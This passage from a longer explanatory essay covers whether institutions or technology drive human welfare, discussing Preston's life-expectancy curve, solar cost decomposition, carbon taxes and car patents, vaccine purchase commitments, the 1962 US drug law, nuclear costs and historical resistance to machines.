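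The curve also moved upwards, so a country with a given real income had a longer life expectancy in the 1960s than in the 1930s. To see how Preston used this shift, suppose a country's life expectancy is 45 when income is $1,000, and the old curve predicts 48 at $2,000. If income doubles over thirty years and life expectancy reaches 60, moving along the old curve explains three of the 15 extra years, or 20 per cent, and the upward shift explains the other 12.

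Preston calculated that income growth explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the worldwide rise in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He credited the rest to other factors, such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides. Many of these came from richer countries and cost little to use.

Johnson similarly reports that life expectancy in poor countries moved much closer to that in rich ones between the 1930s and 1980, while the income gap persisted. A government can run a vaccination campaign without courts that investors trust, and newly independent governments, often working with the World Health Organization, reduced deaths from infectious disease even where he considers their economic institutions extractive.

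Some poor countries had much higher life expectancies than their incomes would suggest. In the early 1980s, Sri Lanka had an income of about $320 per person and a life expectancy of about 69. Oil had raised Oman's income to about $6,000 per person, but its life expectancy was only about 52. Sri Lanka had provided free health care and schooling for decades and had sprayed houses against malaria-carrying mosquitoes, while Oman had begun building modern health services only around 1970. Oman's life expectancy later rose quickly as those services spread.

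Costa Rica's infant death rate fell from 68 per 1,000 births in 1970 to about 20 in 1980. The demographer Luis Rosero-Bixby attributed about 40 per cent of the fall to primary health care, which the government had extended to poorer areas through home visits and local clinics. Costa Ricans now live about as long as Americans, though their incomes are roughly a third as high.

These examples support public action, but Preston's calculation doesn't measure what governments achieved, because "factors other than income" include medicines that families bought and hygiene that mothers learned from neighbours, as well as clean water. Income also matters more than the calculation may suggest, because it helps pay for clinics. In *Wealthier is Healthier* (1996), Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers estimated that slow growth in the 1980s caused more than half a million extra child deaths in developing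 countries in 1990.

### Growth and who shares in it

The institutions that lengthen lives can differ from those that raise incomes. In China, life expectancy rose by about 20 years between 1950 and 1980, when the state had abolished most private business and incomes were very low. Mass vaccination, sanitation campaigns and basic rural health care probably explain much of the rise. But the same unchecked government caused the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people.

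The colonial study tests only part of the institutional view. An agency designed the study's measure of institutions for foreign investors, so it provides little information about unions, schools or public health. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the risks to foreign and domestic investors are closely related, and that other measures of institutions give similar results. The study's outcome measure, income per person, also doesn't show who receives the gains.

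Secure property for some people can also mean great losses for others. The settlers of North America gained courts and land rights that helped them invest in new technology, but they took much of their land from Indigenous people. Johnson writes that Indigenous people there typically fared no better than those in extractive colonies.

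## Whether governments can choose which technologies get built

Courts, unions and public schools mostly affect how far a technology spreads and who gains from it. Some supporters of the institutional view go further and say societies can decide which technologies get invented. According to the theory of directed technical change, a government can do this by changing the prices and profits that inventors expect. Governments have tried to steer invention in solar panels, cars, vaccines, crops and aircraft. Some of these efforts succeeded on a huge scale, and others wasted billions.

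### How solar panels became cheap

In 1980 a solar panel, or module, cost about $29 for every watt it could produce in full sunshine. By 2012 it cost $1.08, after adjusting for inflation. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, divided the fall among its causes. They began with an equation for the cost of a module, which in simplified form is:

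cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per module × share of modules without faults)

Every part of the equation changed at once, so it's hard to say how much each change saved. Suppose a module costs $100 and produces 10 watts, or $10 a watt. Engineers then halve its cost to $50 and double its output to 20 watts, which brings it down to $2.50 a watt. If the cheaper materials came first, they saved $5 a watt and the higher output saved $2.50. If the higher output came first, the figures are the other way round. Logarithms avoid this problem:

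share of the saving = ln(factor by which one change cut the cost) ÷ ln(factor by which all changes cut it)

In the example, each change halves the cost, and together they divide it by four. Each therefore accounts for ln 2 ÷ ln 4, or half, of the $7.50 saving. Kavlak and colleagues made this calculation separately for silicon, other materials and factory costs, and added up the results.

They then sorted the improvements by cause. They counted an improvement as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came gradually from repeating routine work.

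| Change, 1980–2012 | Share of the fall in cost | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| More of the sunlight converted to electricity | 23% | Research |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 21% | Half research, half scale |
| Cheaper silicon | 16% | Mostly the computer chip industry |
| Less silicon in each wafer | 14% | Research |
| Larger wafers | 11% | Research |
| Larger factories | 11% | Scale |
| Fewer faulty modules | 7% | Learning by doing |
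| Other factory costs, which rose | −4% | Not assigned |

In total, research accounts for 59 per cent of the fall, scale for 22 per cent and learning by doing for 7 per cent. Research mattered most before 2001. After that, the largest saving came from bigger factories, as the typical plant grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts of modules a year.

### How much of the credit belongs to policy

Some governments guaranteed high prices for solar power or made electricity companies buy a minimum amount of renewable power. These policies created customers, which gave firms a reason to build larger factories and do their own research. Kavlak and colleagues credited the policies with about 60 per cent of the fall in solar costs. That share includes all the savings from scale and learning, and half of those from research, because private firms paid for roughly half of research spending. If private research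 had achieved nothing, the share would be about a third. MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* attributes roughly another 30 per cent to government-funded research.

The engineering part of this analysis is careful, but the 60 per cent is not an estimate of what would have happened without the policies. To treat it as one, we would have to assume that the solar industry could not have grown or done any research without them. Some customers, such as telephone companies with remote masts, bought panels without a subsidy, and more would have done so as prices fell. The researchers also attribute up to 23 per cent of the savings to developments outside the solar industry.

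The results also depend on the model. In an earlier study, Gregory Nemet, a professor of public affairs, attributed 46 per cent of the fall in solar module costs between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues put the factories' share at 8 per cent. Nemet nevertheless told MIT News that policies in Japan, Germany, Spain, California and China had driven the growth of the market. Policy probably caused a large part of the fall in cost, but nobody knows the exact share.

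Solar power has become much cheaper since 2012. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, found that modules in Europe sold for 7 to 25 cents a watt in early 2026, depending on the type. Electricity from new large solar farms cost $44 per megawatt hour in 2025, 89 per cent less than in 2010. About 91 per cent of new solar projects produced cheaper electricity than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant nearby. The $44 doesn't include the cost of supplying power at night. With enough batteries to provide power 95 per cent of the time, the cost at sunny sites was just under $85 per megawatt hour.

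Some of the recent fall in solar module prices may not last. Dardour and colleagues report that prices dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese companies built so many factories, and that some firms sold modules for less than they cost to make. Policy can also raise prices. The median price of modules imported into the United States has risen more than 40% since the country imposed new tariffs, according to Casey (2026, *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%*).

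In 2016 German electricity users paid more than €20 billion in surcharges to support renewable power, much of it for solar panels installed when they were expensive. People in Pakistan or South Africa who buy cheap panels today benefit from that spending without having contributed to it. This external benefit explains why private firms had little reason to pay for the early growth themselves.

### Fuel prices and car patents

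A fuel tax can influence what gets invented without requiring officials to choose an engine. Aghion and colleagues tested this in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), using car industry patents from 80 countries. They counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for internal combustion engines as dirty.

Fuel prices and clean patents could rise together for unrelated reasons, so the researchers needed differences between firms. As Hémous (2024), in *Green Innovation*, explains in a lecture on the study, carmakers sell in several countries, and each therefore faces its own average fuel price. Suppose one carmaker makes 80 per cent of its sales in Germany and another makes 20 per cent there. If a tax raises German fuel prices by 10 per cent, the average price facing the first firm's customers rises by about 8 per cent and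 the average facing the second's by about 2 per cent. If the tax encourages clean invention, the first firm's clean patents should increase more. In simplified form, the equation is:

clean patents = exp(a × ln(fuel price two years earlier) + b × ln(past clean patents) + c × ln(past dirty patents) + other factors)

A 10 per cent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 per cent more clean patents and about 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to stick with the kind of technology they had developed before, and firms in countries with many clean inventions produced more clean inventions themselves. A temporary push towards clean technology could therefore have lasting effects, while delay makes the change more expensive. In a simulation, fuel prices had to rise by about 40 per cent for clean technology to overtake dirty technology within 15 years.

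The study is good evidence that prices affect what carmakers invent. It's weaker evidence that drivers benefited, because the clean patents included many for hydrogen cars, which few people have bought. It also can't show what else the engineers might have invented.

### Paying for vaccines in advance

In medicine, governments can change what companies expect to earn by promising to buy a product or by reducing the risk of lawsuits. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policies that did this for vaccines against six diseases. In 1986 the government began protecting makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits over side effects. In 1991 it recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began paying for flu vaccination.

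The policies aimed to get more people vaccinated with existing vaccines, but they also made new ones more profitable. Finkelstein compared the six diseases with others that the policies didn't affect. The policies led to about 2.5 times as many new clinical trials, which test vaccines on people. For every extra dollar of expected yearly revenue, companies invested about 6 cents more a year in development. Before the policies, trials had not been increasing faster for the six diseases than for the others, so the policies were probably not a response to new inventions.

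But Finkelstein found no increase in patents or animal tests, which come earlier in development. The companies seem to have moved existing ideas forward without doing more basic research. For most of the diseases, the extra development was wasteful, because new vaccines took sales from existing ones without improving health. In one case, however, new vaccines brought larger benefits than wider use of the old one.

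Companies have another reason to avoid making vaccines for poor countries. Once a company has built its factory, buyers can insist on a price that covers only the cost of making each dose, not the factory. An advance purchase commitment solves this by fixing the price before the company invests. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Manufacturers agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose in the long run, and the donors' money paid them another $3.50 a dose for early doses.

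Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the pneumococcal vaccine programme had helped vaccinate more than 150 million children and had saved about 700,000 lives. Pneumococcal vaccination in poor countries caught up with the global rate about five years faster than rotavirus vaccination, which had no such commitment. Because two companies had nearly finished their pneumococcal vaccines before the programme began, it shows that a commitment can get factories built, but not that it can get a new vaccine developed.

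Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, committed well over $10 billion to several Covid vaccines and paid companies to build production lines before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Moderna received about $1 billion for development and an order worth $1.5 billion. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, but had a $1.95 billion order that depended on approval by regulators. Regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years.

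Warp Speed's planners expected some of the vaccines they backed to fail, and some did. Merck abandoned its vaccines, and Sanofi and GSK, which had an order worth up to $2.1 billion, had none authorised until late 2022. Estimates of the deaths that Covid vaccines prevented worldwide range from 2.5 million by late 2024 to more than 14 million in the first year of vaccination alone. Only some of those prevented deaths can be credited to Warp Speed, because companies would have made vaccines without it, though probably later and in smaller quantities. Even so, a few months' delay could have cost far more than the programme did.

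### Better seeds for poor farmers

The Green Revolution, Andreessen's example of technology defeating starvation, began with research that was not meant to make a profit. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government started a programme to improve crops. Its best-known scientist, Norman Borlaug, bred wheat with short, strong stems that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. In 1966 a non-profit institute in the Philippines released a similar kind of rice. The governments of India and Pakistan imported the new wheat seed and helped farmers to buy fertiliser.

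Private companies had little reason to do this work. A farmer who buys improved wheat or rice can save some of the grain as seed for next year and share it with neighbours, so a company might sell it to each village only once. Companies did invest in hybrid maize, because seed saved from it yields poorly and farmers have to buy new seed every year.

Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender estimated the effects of the Green Revolution in *Two Blades of Grass* (2021). Breeders released improved varieties of ten crops at different times, and each country's climate determined which of those crops its farmers could grow. They compared countries that could use new varieties early with those that had to wait. They estimated that the new varieties raised crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010, and that a ten-year delay would have made income per person in the developing world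 17 per cent lower in 2010.

Those are very large benefits for a modest research budget. But the seeds needed fertiliser and often irrigation, which drained groundwater in parts of India. Breeders also worked first on crops for well-watered land, so most African farmers benefited much later.

### Expensive failures

In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that could fly at twice the speed of sound. They expected it to cost less than £200 million, but it cost more than £1 billion. Concorde flew as fast as its designers had promised, but it used so much fuel and carried so few passengers that only the two countries' national airlines bought it. Many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise, which reduced the market further. The United States spent about $1 billion on a rival before Congress stopped the project in 1971. The Soviet Union's supersonic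 airliner carried passengers for less than a year.

After oil prices rose in the 1970s, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support fuels made from coal and shale. It aimed to produce 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Oil prices then fell, the new fuels couldn't compete, and Congress closed the corporation in 1986, when production was a tiny fraction of the target. A separate federal programme guaranteed a $1.5 billion loan for a plant in North Dakota that turned coal into gas. Its owners defaulted in 1985, and the government later sold it for $85 million and a share of future profits.

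State support for technology, like regulation, can look better than it is because people remember the successes. Millions of people see solar panels every day, but hardly anyone sees a plant for making oil from shale. Opponents of state support make the opposite mistake when they treat one failure as typical. Solyndra, an American solar company, went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a federal loan of about $535 million. The federal government also lent Tesla $465 million, which Tesla repaid early.

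A fair test has to count all of a government's projects together. Suppose a government puts $1 billion into each of ten technologies. Nine fail, and one produces benefits worth $15 billion. The successful project returns 15 times its cost, but the programme as a whole returns $1.50 for every dollar spent.

In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Linda Cohen and Roger Noll examined six large American programmes, including supersonic aircraft and synthetic fuels. They judged only one, NASA's work on communications satellites, clearly worth its cost. Solar power, another of the six, had made technical progress before the government cut its budget in the 1980s. It has since become widely used, which shows that the verdict on a technology can change decades later.

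### Whether society can steer away from automation

In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that governments could redirect digital technology as they have begun to redirect energy technology. They want more machines that give people new tasks or help them do their work better. One of their examples, which Gans quotes, is software that examines pictures of the eye for damage from diabetes. Diagnosis improved much more when the software passed difficult cases to specialists. Acemoglu and Johnson propose subsidies for technologies that increase the labour share. They consider taxes on automation impractical for now, because officials can't easily distinguish automation from other uses of computers.

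In his Noahpinion review, Noah Smith objects that nobody can tell in advance which inventions will replace workers. Some leading experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists grew as the tools arrived. He also says the book contains no example of a government or union that pushed a company towards a different technology in order to help workers. Acemoglu's example of the dockworkers' union doesn't answer this objection, because the union bargained over how ports used containers, which already existed.

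City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, questions the distinction. It argues that Acemoglu and Johnson praise railways for creating work in other industries, but that textile machines also created work for mechanics, shopkeepers, dockers and sailors. It adds that Acemoglu and Johnson fear government misuse of AI, yet would give officials more discretion over technology.

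The best reply to Smith is that governments can steer technology through prices, without judging individual inventions. Hémous and other economists applied the method of the car study to machinery patents and workers' pay. They estimated that when the wages of low-skilled workers rise by 10 per cent, firms produce 20 to 50 per cent more automation patents. So inventors respond to the cost of labour, at least in machinery, even if they can't predict every effect of their inventions. A government that stopped taxing labour more heavily than equipment would weaken the incentive to automate without deciding which machines count as automation.

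### Disagreement about the harm

Steering technology is worth attempting only if automation does the harm that Acemoglu and Johnson describe. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in 2020 that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers reduced wages by about 0.4 per cent. But Smith points out that, in the same study, investment in information technology more broadly had either no effect or a positive one on jobs and pay. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Johnson's argument that digital technology caused much of the rise in inequality.

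The result doesn't rule out harm from particular kinds of software. Information technology includes payroll programs that replace clerks and design programs that help engineers, and the two effects could cancel out in an average. In a 2022 study, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked more directly at groups of workers whose tasks machines had taken over. They attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the change in American pay differences between 1980 and 2016 to this loss of tasks. Their finding is about relative pay and doesn't show that automation lowered the average wage.

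Smith also lists studies from Canada, Spain, Japan and elsewhere that link robots to higher employment. Many of them measured employment at the companies that bought the robots. Those companies can grow by taking customers from rivals, whose workers then lose their jobs. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found this pattern in France, where companies that adopted robots hired more people but employment in their industries as a whole fell. Business taken from rivals is a weaker explanation for the gains in those studies on Smith's list that cover whole industries or local areas.

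Gans disputes two assumptions behind the case for steering AI. The first is that AI raises productivity only a little. He replies that coding tools had already made programmers up to 50 per cent more productive. The second is that companies adopt AI without thinking enough about what experienced workers contribute. He sees no evidence of this, and notes that hospitals kept their radiologists. He is probably right that many uses of AI are highly productive, especially as the technology has improved greatly since he wrote. But highly productive AI can still hurt the workers it replaces, and a company can plan carefully for its own future without considering what those workers lose.

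### What a government can measure

Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide in any car and any country. A government can therefore tax carbon without predicting what engineers will invent. It can also pay for each vaccine dose that passes its trials, or measure how much wheat a new variety yields. As well as being measurable, a target has to be close to something people value. Concorde met its target for speed, but that target didn't meet this second condition.

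The labour share is much harder to use. Suppose a company adds $100 of value and pays $60 in wages, so its labour share is 60 per cent. Its product then becomes fashionable, and higher prices raise the value it adds to $120 while wages stay the same. The labour share falls to 50 per cent, although no machine has replaced anyone. The same software could also raise the share in a growing company and lower it in a shrinking one. Officials could wait several years and reward technologies that turned out well, but they would still struggle to separate the technology's effect from the effects of other changes.

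Smith suggests subsidising wages instead, funded by taxes on income from capital. In the earlier example, a payroll tax raised the cost of a worker to $25 an hour and made a $22 machine worth building. A subsidy of $4 an hour would cut that cost to $21, and the machine would no longer be worth building. To set the subsidy, officials need to know only what the worker earns. A union that wins higher pay has the opposite effect on invention, because it makes the machine more attractive to the employer.

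## Benefits that came without policy, and policies that did harm

Supporters of wage subsidies or carbon taxes are sometimes wrong to think that markets would do worse if left alone. Many gains from technology reached people without a law aimed at producing them, and some laws kept useful technology from people who needed it. These cases are the best evidence that technology improves lives by itself, and they should be checked as carefully as the evidence for regulation.

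### How little innovators keep

Andreessen's claim that 98 per cent of the value of new technology goes to society comes from a 2004 paper by William Nordhaus, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Schumpeterian profits are what a firm earns from an innovation beyond the normal return on its capital. Company accounts don't list them separately, so Nordhaus compared profits with productivity growth in American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept most of the savings from better methods, profits should have risen as productivity grew, but they hardly did.

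Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 per cent of the value they create, and that this share then shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as rivals catch up. Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth. Over twenty years that comes to about $35 out of $2,000, or a little under 2 per cent. Nordhaus's own figure was 2.2 per cent. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the value they created.

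Nordhaus's method probably understates the share of innovation's value that innovators keep. He used the profits of all firms together, so the losses of firms with outdated products cancel some of the innovators' gains. He also counted all productivity growth as the value of innovation, including growth that came from public research. And his data end in 2001, before the largest technology companies earned profits close to today's. But the true share would have to be many times higher than his estimate to overturn his conclusion that most of the value goes to other people.

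The people who benefit from an invention aren't necessarily the ones who lose their jobs to it. Suppose a machine saves a million households $200 a year each, and 5,000 workers lose $20,000 a year each. Households gain $200 million and workers lose $100 million, a net gain of $100 million. But a displaced worker saves only $200 as a shopper and loses $20,000 in pay. That loss of pay is the same whether the inventor keeps 2 per cent of the invention's value or 50 per cent.

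### Phones on fishing boats

The strongest study of a benefit that nobody legislated for is Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007), which followed 300 sardine fishing units in northern Kerala, in south-west India, every week from 1996 to 2001. Before mobile phones arrived, fishermen at sea couldn't find out prices, so they sold their catch at the nearest beach. One morning in January 1997, eleven boats at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their fish, while 27 buyers at two beaches within 15 kilometres were about to go home with nothing.

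Phone companies extended coverage along the coast in stages, starting with the largest city. The table shows the average gap, in rupees per kilogram, between the highest and lowest sardine prices among five markets in each area on the same morning.

| Area | No coverage | Kozhikode covered (from January 1997) | Kannur added (from July 1998) | Kasaragod added (from May 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
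| Kozhikode | 7.60 | 1.86 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| Kannur | 8.19 | 7.30 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| Kasaragod | 8.24 | 7.27 | 7.60 | 2.56 |

When phones reached Kozhikode, the gap there narrowed by 5.7 rupees, while in Kannur, which had no phones yet, it narrowed by 0.9. The difference gives an effect of about 4.8 rupees. The same thing happened in the other two areas when phones arrived there.

Fishermen now rang several buyers before choosing where to land, and about a third of them sold outside their home market on a typical day. Previously, between 5 and 8 per cent had failed to sell their catch, and that share fell to zero. Profits rose by about 8 per cent after the cost of the phones, and shop prices fell by about 4 per cent. Boats with phones gained 184 rupees a day, and boats without them gained 97 because they no longer arrived at a glutted beach. Consumers also gained, but by well under 1 per cent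 of their spending.

Prices converged within weeks of each arrival, and the size of the catch did not change, so it's hard to think of another cause. It is less clear how far the result applies to other goods, because sardines spoil within a day, which makes bad information unusually costly. Jenny Aker found in 2010 that mobile phones reduced differences in grain prices between markets in Niger by 10 to 16 per cent, a much smaller effect. In 2012 Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten reported that sending prices by text message to farmers in Maharashtra, India, had no clear effect on their earnings.

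Private companies built the Kerala network to make money, and Jensen notes that government and charity projects to provide farmers with information have often done less well. But the companies could build it only because the Indian government had given up its monopoly on telephone service and licensed private operators a few years earlier. The beaches also already had institutions that helped. Their markets had many small buyers and sellers, and fishermen and traders almost never broke a deal made by phone, since both needed a good reputation. In some fishing communities, a boat owner who has borrowed from a trader must sell the catch to that trader, so a phone would be of little use. Kerala's fishermen therefore needed open markets and a government willing to let new companies in, but no policy specifically for fish or phones.

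### The 1962 drug law

A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Many pregnant women took it, and it caused birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom had missing or shortened limbs. American law already required companies to show that a new drug was safe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept thalidomide off the American market because the company seeking approval had not tested it properly.

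Congress responded to the scandal with the drug amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, not only that it was safe. The FDA also gained control over tests on people, and drugs no longer went on sale automatically if the agency failed to object within 60 days.

Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who call the law a worse tragedy than the drug. They say it would have done little or nothing to prevent the birth defects, and that people have died ever since because it led companies to develop fewer medicines. This criticism is fair to the rule on effectiveness, since thalidomide did work as a sedative, but less fair to the new controls on testing. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" thalidomide tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients,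 of whom 624 were reportedly pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who took these tablets early in pregnancy. Doctors had no legal duty at the time to tell patients that the drug was experimental, but the new rules required consent.

Sam Peltzman published the best-known attack on the 1962 drug amendments in 1973. Econlib reports that he counted an average of 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and 16 a year in the decade after. He used the growth in demand for medicines up to 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer useless drugs, but lost $350 million to $450 million a year, mainly because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them.

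The shortfall had other possible causes. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries, thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, and safety tests had become more elaborate. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, tried to separate the effects of these causes from the effect of the law by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies worked with the same science and had also lived through the thalidomide scandal, but Britain didn't require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows the number of new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per million inflation-adjusted dollars of research.

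| Years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity per dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and nearly threefold in Britain. Dividing the first fall by the second suggests that the U.S. law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Grabowski and colleagues estimated the increase at 1.8 to 2.3 times, more than a third of the total rise in costs. British research productivity then fell sharply in the early 1970s, when Britain tightened its own rules.

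The comparison has only two years of British figures from before 1962, so its baseline is unreliable. Other biases probably make the law's effect look too small, because Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American standards. Peltzman was probably right that the law greatly reduced the number of new drugs, but wrong to blame it for the entire fall.

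### Whether the lost drugs were any good

Having fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones didn't work. Peltzman concluded from the judgments of hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association that fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs had been ineffective, both before and after 1962. But in a government review of about 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962, thirty expert panels found only 12 per cent effective for everything their makers claimed, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

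These figures measure different things. A drug that cured one infection but not the four others on its label would fail the review's strict test but still be useful. By 1984 the FDA had judged about 30 per cent of the products ineffective. Many were combinations or new versions of existing drugs, while Peltzman counted only new chemicals. Neither figure covers the drugs that companies never developed because of the law, and nobody can test those.

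Some drugs that America lacked were on sale in Britain, so researchers could examine them. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the two countries and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from their stricter rules. When senators challenged Peltzman to name a valuable missing drug, he mentioned practolol, a heart medicine with fewer side effects for patients with asthma. In the mid-1970s doctors discovered that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Other heart drugs of the same type proved safe and valuable, so the delay in approving this type of drug protected some American patients and harmed others.

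Officials had little reason to weigh those two groups equally. Seidman quotes FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt, who could find no congressional hearing on the agency's failure to approve a drug, though Congress often held hearings to criticise approvals. Between 1968 and 1972 the agency approved no new heart drugs, partly because a single suspicious official could block them. Economists predict this kind of government failure. The costs also favoured big firms. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies.

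But the FDA could shorten the delays without giving up the test of effectiveness. It removed some bottlenecks in the early 1970s, and Wardell told Congress in 1974 that the agency had improved markedly. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. So part of the harm that critics blamed on the law came from understaffing at the FDA.

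### Why nuclear power became expensive

Nuclear power is the other standard example of regulation that held back a useful technology. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that tighter safety rules had made American plants four times as expensive. Regulators often changed the rules during construction, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so builders had to tear out finished work while interest on their loans mounted.

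In the most careful study of these costs, published in 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found a smaller role for regulation. More than half of the rise in the cost of American plants between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervision, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell that keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules accounted for only part of the increase. Construction had also become inefficient, with productivity at recent plants up to 13 times lower than the industry expected.

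Cohen's side can reply that regulation often causes soft costs. If a rule changes and engineers spend a year redrawing the pipes, the accounts record the cost as engineering, not regulation. The study is more reliable on where the money went than on why, so regulation probably accounts for more of the rise than the safety features alone suggest, though nobody has measured how much more.

South Korea's record suggests that unstable rules and designs do more damage than strict ones. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus reported in 2016 that the cost of building nuclear reactors fell there over several decades, as the same companies repeatedly built similar designs under a national safety regulator. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues objected that these figures leave out interest and that outsiders couldn't audit the Korean data.

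Making nuclear power expensive or banning it can also cause deaths, because more polluting power stations may take its place. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany closed many of its reactors early. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal replaced much of the lost electricity and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. But nuclear power is an odd example of a technology that markets would have spread unaided, because American reactors grew out of military research, and since 1957 a federal law has limited what their owners must pay after an accident.

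### Guilds, licences and machine-breakers

The drug and reactor rules at least aimed to protect the public, but governments have also blocked machines to protect people whose work competed with the machines. Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, argues that people who stand to lose from a new technology turn to politics because they can't beat it in the market. In sixteenth-century Nuremberg, the coppersmith Hans Spaichl invented a better lathe, and the city council at first rewarded him. After other craftsmen objected, the council tried to buy the lathe to suppress it, and finally threatened to jail anyone who sold one.

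Guilds, the associations that controlled a trade in each town, stood to gain from such bans. But they also trained apprentices, and the historian S. R. Epstein credited them with spreading skills. Occupational licences can serve the same purpose as the bans today. In 2016 South Carolina barred doctors from prescribing glasses based only on an online eye test. Optometrists had lobbied for the law, and legislators passed it over the governor's veto.

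Mokyr thinks Europe escaped permanent stagnation partly because it had many rival states. An inventor persecuted in one city could move to another, and a ruler who let guilds block every machine risked losing trade and tax revenue to a neighbour.

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey distinguishes technologies that help workers do their jobs from those that replace them. He argues that for centuries rulers resisted the second kind because they feared unemployed craftsmen more than they wanted growth. Elizabeth I is said to have refused William Lee a patent on his knitting machine in 1589 because it would turn her subjects into beggars. By the late eighteenth century, British governments feared foreign competition more than unemployed craftsmen, and manufacturers had gained influence over government. When the Luddites smashed textile machines between 1811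 and 1813, the government sent about 12,000 troops against them, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death.

Supporters of the automatic view can use this history to argue that progress comes when governments stop protecting old trades. But the British government also used the army to defend the machines, at a time when most of the people who lost from them couldn't vote. Supporters might answer that protecting property is a general rule, not a technology policy. That's true of the use of troops, but it doesn't explain how a government could get the same result when displaced workers can vote.

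Frey worries that people who lose from technology and get nothing in return will vote to stop it. One remedy he discusses is wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job. In the earlier example, households could compensate the workers in full and still be $100 million better off if the payments cost nothing to administer. The workers would then have no financial reason to oppose the machine.

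Some evidence suggests that better job prospects reduce resistance to new technology. In 1830, farm labourers rioted across southern and eastern England and destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found in a 2020 study that riots were much more likely in parishes that had the machines, but that the link was weaker where labourers could find other jobs. The finding that other jobs reduced unrest does not show that government payments would have done the same.

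Phones met little resistance on the beaches of Kerala because they left hardly anyone worse off. Fishermen could see whether a phone was worth its price, rival boats could buy one too, and the calls harmed nobody outside the sale. Where those conditions hold, people can benefit quickly from a technology without a policy designed for it, and a rule that makes them wait for permission is likely to do harm. The case for public action is much stronger where buyers can't judge a product, as with thalidomide, or where some people lose their trade. But public action can be slow and one-sided, as the FDA's was in the late 1960s.

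## Who gains from AI so far, and what economists project

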